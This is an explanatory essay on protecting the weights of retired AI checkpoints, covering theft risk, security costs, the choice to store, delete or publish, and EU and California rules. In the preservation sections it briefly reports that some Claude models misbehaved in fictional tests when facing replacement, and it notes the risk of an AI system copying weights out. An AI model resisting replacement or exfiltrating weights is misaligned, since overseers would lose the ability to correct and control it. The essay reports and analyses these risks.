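Under this formula, the first dollar spent on security lowers the chance of theft most when the attacker's chance of success is neither very high nor very low. With $\alpha$ at 1 per $100 million, that dollar lowers the chance about seven times as much against an attacker with a 50 percent chance of success as against one with a 95 percent chance. A developer that stood to lose $1 billion would spend nothing extra to stop the stronger attacker. If the $2 billion of external harm is also counted, spending about $740 million to lower that attacker's chance from 95 to 65 percent would be worthwhile. Choosing not to defend against states can therefore be a sensible business decision and still be bad for everyone else. However, nobody knows whether security against states follows this formula.

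Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. More computing sites, some with weaker security, give attackers more places to try, and AI makes the attackers more capable. According to ai.rud.is, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or copy its models through the normal service. A developer that improves its filters and customer checks but not its weight security may therefore push some determined attackers towards theft.

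In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the company's secrets. That may be true of code and documents, but an employee account doesn't necessarily give access to the weights, which should have extra protection.

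Contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned about this from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could use the models but didn't get the weights, so the case is better evidence about detection than about theft.

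In another incident, unmonitored AI agents were working on a group of Anthropic's computers with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone, according to ai.rud.is. A thief copying files would try not to leave such an obvious sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of its sensitive computers.

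In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with some perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and others well behind. If that was right, the leading companies had moved up by less than one level in a year and a half. The two assessments used different evidence, so the comparison is loose, but neither suggests that any company was close to SL5. In 2024, after interviewing 32 experts, RAND had warned that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would need far more investment than developers seemed likely to make.

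Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the laboratories say about the risks and what they spend on security. She told the Financial Times that they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". One explanation, illustrated by the worked example, is that a company can sincerely believe its model is dangerous even though the harm would cost the company itself almost nothing.

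### What better security costs

No developer seems to have published the cost of reaching SL4 or SL5. Equipment and guards may be the smaller part of that cost. Rosen says better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more closely and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models.

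Thiergart describes specific obstacles to SL5. Dividing information among staff as strictly as secret government programmes do would make AI research unacceptably slow. American security clearances take too long for the industry, and many of its engineers aren't US citizens. Working beside an isolated data centre would be safer, but few engineers want to move to the desert. It's also unclear whether a company could keep serving customers from a model protected at SL5.

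Tighter security could cost a developer more in slower research than in equipment. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch, a rate of roughly $15 billion a year. If tighter security wasted 5 percent of that, it would cost about $750 million a year, more than the $552 million social ceiling in the example. Protecting one checkpoint like the one in the example would not justify that cost, but the security could still be a good investment because it would protect every checkpoint the company owns, as well as its research methods.

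Delay costs the company still more in lost customers. At the depreciation rate used here, a new model released a month late gets a market share roughly a fifth to a quarter smaller than if it had been released on time. Most of the lost customers choose a rival's model, so the company loses much more than society does. The developer therefore faces a higher cost of security than society does, in addition to undercounting the benefits. A security requirement on all developers would remove much of that extra cost because rivals would slow down too, although foreign competitors and open-weight models could still gain customers.

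Security causes much less disruption when it protects an old checkpoint that no product or research project uses. The company can disconnect the file from its network without slowing anyone's work or delaying answers to customers. The developer may have very little commercial reason to protect such a file, but protecting it well can be inexpensive.

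## Deciding whether to store, delete or publish an old checkpoint, and when protection can end

When a model no longer earns much, its owner can keep selling it, store the weights offline, delete them or publish them. The table compares the four choices for a checkpoint that nobody has stolen.

| Choice | Direct cost | What it exposes | Can the owner change course? | Best reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
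| Keep selling | Servers and staff | Copies on live machines, plus misuse through the service | Yes, unless someone steals a copy | Users keep a model they rely on |
| Store offline | Disks, guards and checks | One or two copies in a vault | Yes, unless someone steals a copy | The owner can retest the model or bring it back |
| Delete | A search for every copy | Nothing, if no copy survives | No | Nobody can steal it |
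| Publish | Almost nothing | The full capability, to anyone with the hardware | No | Anyone can study it, and there is nothing left to guard |

### Keeping an old model on sale

Running a model ties up expensive hardware even if few people use it. xAI's Grok 2, a model from 2024, needs eight processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, according to its download page. If each processor costs $2 an hour to rent, running one copy all year costs about $140,000. Storing the model's 500 gigabytes costs $120 a year at two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical cloud price. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it has to retire models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number.

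Keeping a model on sale also means keeping copies on live servers, often at several sites, and a thief has to steal only one. This risk is acceptable for a checkpoint with hardly any marginal hazard. If the checkpoint is still ahead of free models in a dangerous field, serving a few loyal customers is a poor reason to keep it on those servers.

A retired model's weights sometimes stay on live servers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and formally retired it on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. But paying users of its app can still choose the model, and developers can apply for access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available because many users and researchers were unusually attached to it, and it hasn't promised to do the same for other models. The weights of Opus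 3 therefore still need the protection of a live service. Keeping them on live servers probably adds little danger, because far more capable models were already free to download when Opus 3 retired.

### The cost of a vault

Disk space is cheap enough that its cost hardly matters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists Kimi K3, one of the largest free models, at 1.56 terabytes, which would cost about $375 a year to store at the same cloud price. *Model weight preservation*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, reports that three chatbots each estimated the cost of storing Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than $100 a year. Chatbots are a weak source for this, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

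The expected harm from theft can far exceed the cost of storage. In the earlier budget example, a theft did $2 billion of harm to people outside the company. If a checkpoint in an offline vault has a 0.1 percent chance of being stolen each year, the expected harm is $2 million a year, or $200,000 once free models have reduced the harm from a theft by nine tenths. These figures are invented to illustrate the comparison. Storing a dangerous checkpoint is worthwhile only if its value for research, or to its former users, exceeds the expected harm plus the cost of the vault.

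The owner can make theft less likely by encrypting the file and splitting the key among three people, so that any two of them can open it together. Suppose that each person has a 5 percent chance of giving up their part to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that the thief gets two parts is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

compared with 5 percent if one person holds the whole key. The same arithmetic applies to accidents. If each person has a 5 percent chance of losing their part, the chance that nobody can open the file any more is also 0.7 percent. The thief would need the disk too.

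### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. First, some Claude models misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that retiring models more gently will make this less likely. Second, some users prefer a particular old model even when newer ones are more capable. Third, researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. Fourth, models might have interests that matter morally, though Anthropic calls this reason the most speculative.

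The announcement calls this a "small and low-cost first step". That is true of the disks, but the announcement doesn't explain how the company will protect the files. A developer that keeps six checkpoints a year has 60 after ten years. An intruder who gets into a shared vault can take them all, so the vault needs as much protection as its most dangerous file. That file may well be a model the company used only internally, since free models may take longer to match it.

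In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom sees a considerable case for the promise but objects that the promise has no exceptions. Companies often discover new capabilities in a model months after releasing it. If one of these was an extreme ability to help with biological weapons, keeping the weights could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. A reader suggested keeping such a model in an isolated facility where safety researchers could study it, and deleting it on a fixed date.

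Meditations on Digital Minds calls the objection fairly compelling and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. The post also expresses doubt that keeping the weights does much for the model's welfare, comparing it to preserving a dead person's DNA, which wouldn't bring that person back. If that is right, the welfare argument is too weak to justify keeping a file that could cause a catastrophe.

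An exception for severe hazards seems sensible, but deletion would often achieve less than Haggstrom suggests. The developer needs the model in order to learn what it can do and to help defenders prepare, and the developer's newer checkpoints probably have the same ability. Deleting a checkpoint helps most when its danger is unusual, for example because the developer trained it on dangerous biological data and left that data out of later models.

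### After a bankruptcy or a sale

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights lasts at least for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It doesn't cover what happens to them afterwards, when they may be at greater risk. A bankrupt company loses security staff, and whoever runs it has to raise money for its creditors, possibly by selling the weights. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it sold its customers' genetic data with the rest of the business for $305 million to a non-profit led by one of 23andMe's founders.

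An old checkpoint in a bankruptcy sale would be worth little to an ordinary buyer, who could download a better model for free. The highest bidder might therefore be someone who wanted its dangerous capabilities. The US government can block a foreign purchase on national-security grounds, but it would first have to recognise that a three-year-old checkpoint was dangerous.

A developer can also disappear without going bankrupt. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* describes the dissolution of xAI, one of the leading American developers. Work on its models continues, and its code page now carries the name SpaceXAI. If xAI had made a promise worded like Anthropic's, people could now dispute whether it still applied.

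A developer that wants to keep old weights safely should set aside money for guarding them. It should also decide in advance who will take them if the company fails, such as a national laboratory, and which files to delete if nobody does. It has to make these decisions while it is financially healthy, because a court could treat deletion just before bankruptcy as destroying the creditors' property. A buyer of the company could agree to the same terms in the sale contract.

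### Finding every copy before deleting

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. An owner that encrypted every copy from the start can destroy the key instead, which makes all of them unreadable at once.

Finding the copies is harder. Besides the main file there may be backups, copies at cloud companies, compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware, and copies that researchers made for experiments. If there are 40 copies and the owner has a 1 percent chance of overlooking each one, the chance that at least one survives is

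$$1-0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

A forgotten copy is riskier than one in secure storage, because nobody guards a file they believe no longer exists. If the developer still sells another version built on the same base, a thief can also get most of the same capabilities by stealing that one.

Deletion also prevents the owner from testing the checkpoint again. The EU's code requires developers to keep a detailed description of each model's architecture and evaluations for at least ten years after launch, but old test scores don't show what the model could do with a new harness. This matters most if someone has already stolen the weights, because the developer can no longer test what the thief could do with them. A developer that suspects a past theft should therefore keep one well-guarded copy, even of a very dangerous model.

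### Publishing a model after its successor arrives

Publication would satisfy most of Anthropic's reasons for keeping old models, because users and researchers would still have access and the copies would outlast the company. Elon Musk's company xAI is often cited as a developer that publishes each model once it has a successor. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes this as a pattern that began with Grok-1 in 2024.

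The dates only partly support this. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) records that xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, under a licence that allows almost any use. A list of xAI announcements dates its successor, Grok-1.5, to 28 March, so xAI published Grok-1 eleven days before it announced a newer model. The version it published was the base model from October 2023, without the later training that prepares a model for a particular task.

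Grok 2 fits the pattern better. xAI announced it in August 2024, unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025 and published Grok 2's weights in August 2025. By then, free models such as DeepSeek-R1 had almost certainly overtaken it in general ability, so publication probably added little danger. General ability is a weak guide to biological danger, however. The licence prohibits using Grok 2 to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, but a licence won't stop a criminal. Other people have since made seven fine-tuned versions and ten compressed ones, which would survive if xAI withdrew the original.

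Musk also said in August 2025 that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and he confirmed the plan in February 2026. It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*, written after mid-July 2026, found no sign of the release. An owner who relaxed security in February because Grok 3 was about to become freely available would have relied on a release that was at least five months late. Machine Heart reports another promise, to publish an older Grok model with half a trillion weights later in 2026.

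Publishing a checkpoint requires stronger evidence than moving it to a cheaper vault, because the developer can undo the move but not the publication. Even a checkpoint that is no better than the free models may help people find more software flaws, since two equally good models can find different flaws in the same software. People can also search published weights for weaknesses that the developer's newer models share. These dangers are probably small for most old checkpoints, but the developer should test for them before publishing.

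### When the European code lets protection end

Commitment 6 in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to protect a model until its weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Taking a model off the market doesn't end this duty. Signatories must plan for disloyal insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly that kind of outside attack. Signatories should aim for stronger security if the model's capabilities call for it.

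A signatory must keep protecting a retired model but can stop monitoring how people use it. Under the code, post-market monitoring includes gathering information about a model's capabilities and ends when the model leaves the market. An owner can therefore meet the monitoring requirement without retesting a retired checkpoint. Commitment 6 also lets signatories phase in protection as a model's capabilities grow, but it has no provision for phasing protection out.

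The other way protection can end is through the exemption for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that is free to download. This is the only way the duty can end for a developer such as Anthropic, which has signed the code, keeps its weights secret and has promised to preserve them. The wording doesn't require the free model's owner to have published it willingly, so if a thief puts a strong model online, every weaker model may become exempt. The exemption makes sense for hazards where the leaked model is better, because guarding the weaker files no longer keeps those capabilities from anyone.

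### A checkpoint that is weaker overall but stronger in biology

The exemption is less clear for a model with uneven abilities. The table gives invented test scores for an old checkpoint and two free models.

| Test | Old checkpoint | Free model A | Free model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 60 | 70 | 58 |
| Hacking | 40 | 60 | 35 |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 70 | 50 | 75 |

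Suppose only model A exists. If "inferior" means weaker overall, the old checkpoint is exempt and its owner can stop protecting it, even though a thief would then get a model much better at virology than any free one. If "inferior" means weaker in every capability, the checkpoint isn't exempt.

The code's glossary doesn't define the word, but the stricter reading fits the rest of the text better. Commitment 6 is meant to keep the risks from theft acceptable, and an appendix lists hacking separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. A signatory that relied on the looser reading would also take a legal risk, because following the code isn't conclusive evidence of complying with the EU's AI Act.

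The stricter reading can instead keep a checkpoint protected for too long once model B comes out. A thief could now download A for hacking and B for virology, and would gain nothing on these tests from the old checkpoint. But under the glossary's definition, the checkpoint is compared with a single version of a single model, and neither A nor B beats it on all three tests, so the owner would have to keep guarding it. The owner could also have to keep guarding a checkpoint because of a harmless strength, such as writing better poetry.

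A better rule would compare the checkpoint with the best free model for each dangerous capability separately. The checkpoint would stay protected while only A existed, and protection could end after B came out if the tests were good enough. The comparison should use the versions with the fewest safeguards.

### California's law and the companies' own policies

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The law's cybersecurity clause covers only "unreleased model weights", according to the copy of the text in the AGORA database of AI policy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law doesn't define "unreleased". If the word refers to weights the developer hasn't published, the clause covers every closed model, including retired ones. If it refers to models that haven't launched, the clause stops covering a checkpoint on the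 day it goes on sale.

The first reading seems more natural, since the clause is about weights and the law uses a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. Under either reading, the clause only requires a company to describe its security practices and doesn't set a minimum level of security.

Other parts of SB 53 apply to released models too. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's storage of a frontier model, and the developer must explain in its framework how it reduces such risks. But a developer has to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe as the law defines it, so the theft of an old checkpoint could stay secret until somebody was hurt.

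SB 53 and the EU code also differ in how they treat free models. SB 53's definition excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a free model gives the same dangerous advice. The developer might still argue that the stolen checkpoint didn't "materially contribute" to harm that the free model would have made possible anyway.

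Old checkpoints could lose legal coverage while they are still dangerous. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and from January 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. If legislators raise the threshold to keep up with new models, the law will no longer cover some older ones.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025, eleven of which cover weight security. In the passages it quotes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the required security depends on what a model can do and doesn't change when the model is retired. Cohere restricts staff access more tightly for unreleased weights than for released ones, regardless of hazard.

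Whether an old model could qualify for weaker protection depends on what the developer's policy compares it to. OpenAI's policy compared a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's compared the expected harm to a baseline without generative AI. Under either test, a checkpoint that counts as dangerous today will still count as dangerous after better models become free. Meta's policy rated a model by whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a free equivalent could lower the model's rating.

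The fixed baselines are useful for new models because a company can't excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's release. But a company that applied them to old models could almost never stop guarding one, so it needs a separate test of marginal hazard for its retired checkpoints.

### How American secrecy rules set an end date

Governments have long had to decide when dangerous information no longer needs protection. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, historically valuable American records automatically lose their classification after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers information that would help develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. Most exempt records lose their classification after 50 years, but those that reveal key design concepts of such weapons can stay secret for longer. The most sensitive nuclear-weapons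 information comes under a separate law and has no automatic end date.

These rules give different kinds of information different end dates. Under the same approach, protection of AI weights against ordinary hacking could end within a year or two, while protection against biological misuse would last much longer. The rules also require someone to justify keeping a record secret after its end date, which prevents officials from classifying everything forever out of habit.

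An automatic end date would be riskier for weights, though. Historians and citizens lose access to government documents that stay secret too long, which is a good reason to release them by default. The public loses much less when a company keeps an obsolete checkpoint secret. It would be better to make the review automatic and keep protecting the weights until the owner can show that a particular hazard has gone.

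Weights also differ from documents because nobody can black out part of them reliably. A government can release a report on a weapons programme with the design details removed. A model's knowledge of virology is spread through the same numbers as everything else it knows, and people can often restore what a developer has trained it to forget. The most dangerous capability therefore determines how the owner has to guard the whole file. If $L_h(t)$ is the security level that hazard $h$ requires at time $t$, the checkpoint needs

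$$L(t)=\max_h L_h(t)$$

For example, a checkpoint that needs only SL2 for its hacking ability but SL4 for its help with biology must stay at SL4.

### A checklist for ending protection

These steps are a proposal based on the evidence about each hazard. An owner could take them when a model leaves the market and repeat them every six to twelve months.

1. List every copy of the checkpoint, including those at cloud companies, and every newer product built on the same base. If one of those products still needs strong protection, the old base checkpoint does too.
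2. Look for signs that someone has already taken a copy. A past theft doesn't make the remaining copies safe to neglect, because other attackers may still want them.
3. Retest the checkpoint and the best free models under the same conditions, without their refusals.
4. For hacking, count the real, unfixed flaws in current software that the checkpoint finds and free models miss. Include old devices that rarely get updates, and attacks with many stages.
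5. For biology, ask experienced biologists to work with both models on realistic but harmless laboratory problems, and check whether DNA screening and outbreak surveillance have actually improved. Without such evidence, keep the protection.
6. For AI research, ask whether a rival would still work faster with the checkpoint than with free models.
7. For fraud, check that a free model writes and speaks about as convincingly.
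8. Have people outside the product team, preferably outside the company, review the results.
9. Reduce protection in stages. Keep the file offline with ordinary business security for at least one more round of tests before considering publication.

The number of tests matters in steps 3 to 5. Suppose the checkpoint and the free models attempt 100 independent dangerous tasks, and the checkpoint never succeeds where the free models fail. The share of such tasks at which only the checkpoint would succeed could still be as high as 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With 20 tasks, it could be as high as 14 percent, so 20 tasks are far too few for a hazard as severe as a pandemic.

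An owner who can't afford the tests in biology can reasonably delete the checkpoint if nobody needs it. Deleting it is cheaper than guarding it for decades in case it is dangerous.

### Signs that protection ended too early

The clearest warning that protection was lowered too early would be a new test result on the old checkpoint. If a better harness lets it do something dangerous that free models still can't, the earlier tests missed part of its capability. The tests may also have overrated a free model because its developer had trained it on the test questions. An owner that has kept the file can discover either problem by repeating the tests, which is a good reason to keep testing for a few years after lowering the protection.

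Repeated attempts to reach an old checkpoint, or a high offer for it, also suggest that it can do something the owner overlooked, because few people should want a checkpoint that is worse than a free model. Some attempts will come from intruders who take whatever they find, but someone who ignores newer files and goes straight for a three-year-old one probably has a reason to want that file in particular.

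Defences can also turn out weaker than the owner expected. A government might abandon a plan to require DNA screening, or manufacturers might stop issuing fixes for old industrial equipment. If the decision depended on such defences improving, the owner should reconsider it, even though the checkpoint hasn't changed.

If the weights are still private and nobody has taken them, the owner can restore the stronger protection within days. If they are public, the owner can only tell the people at risk what the model can do, so they can prepare.
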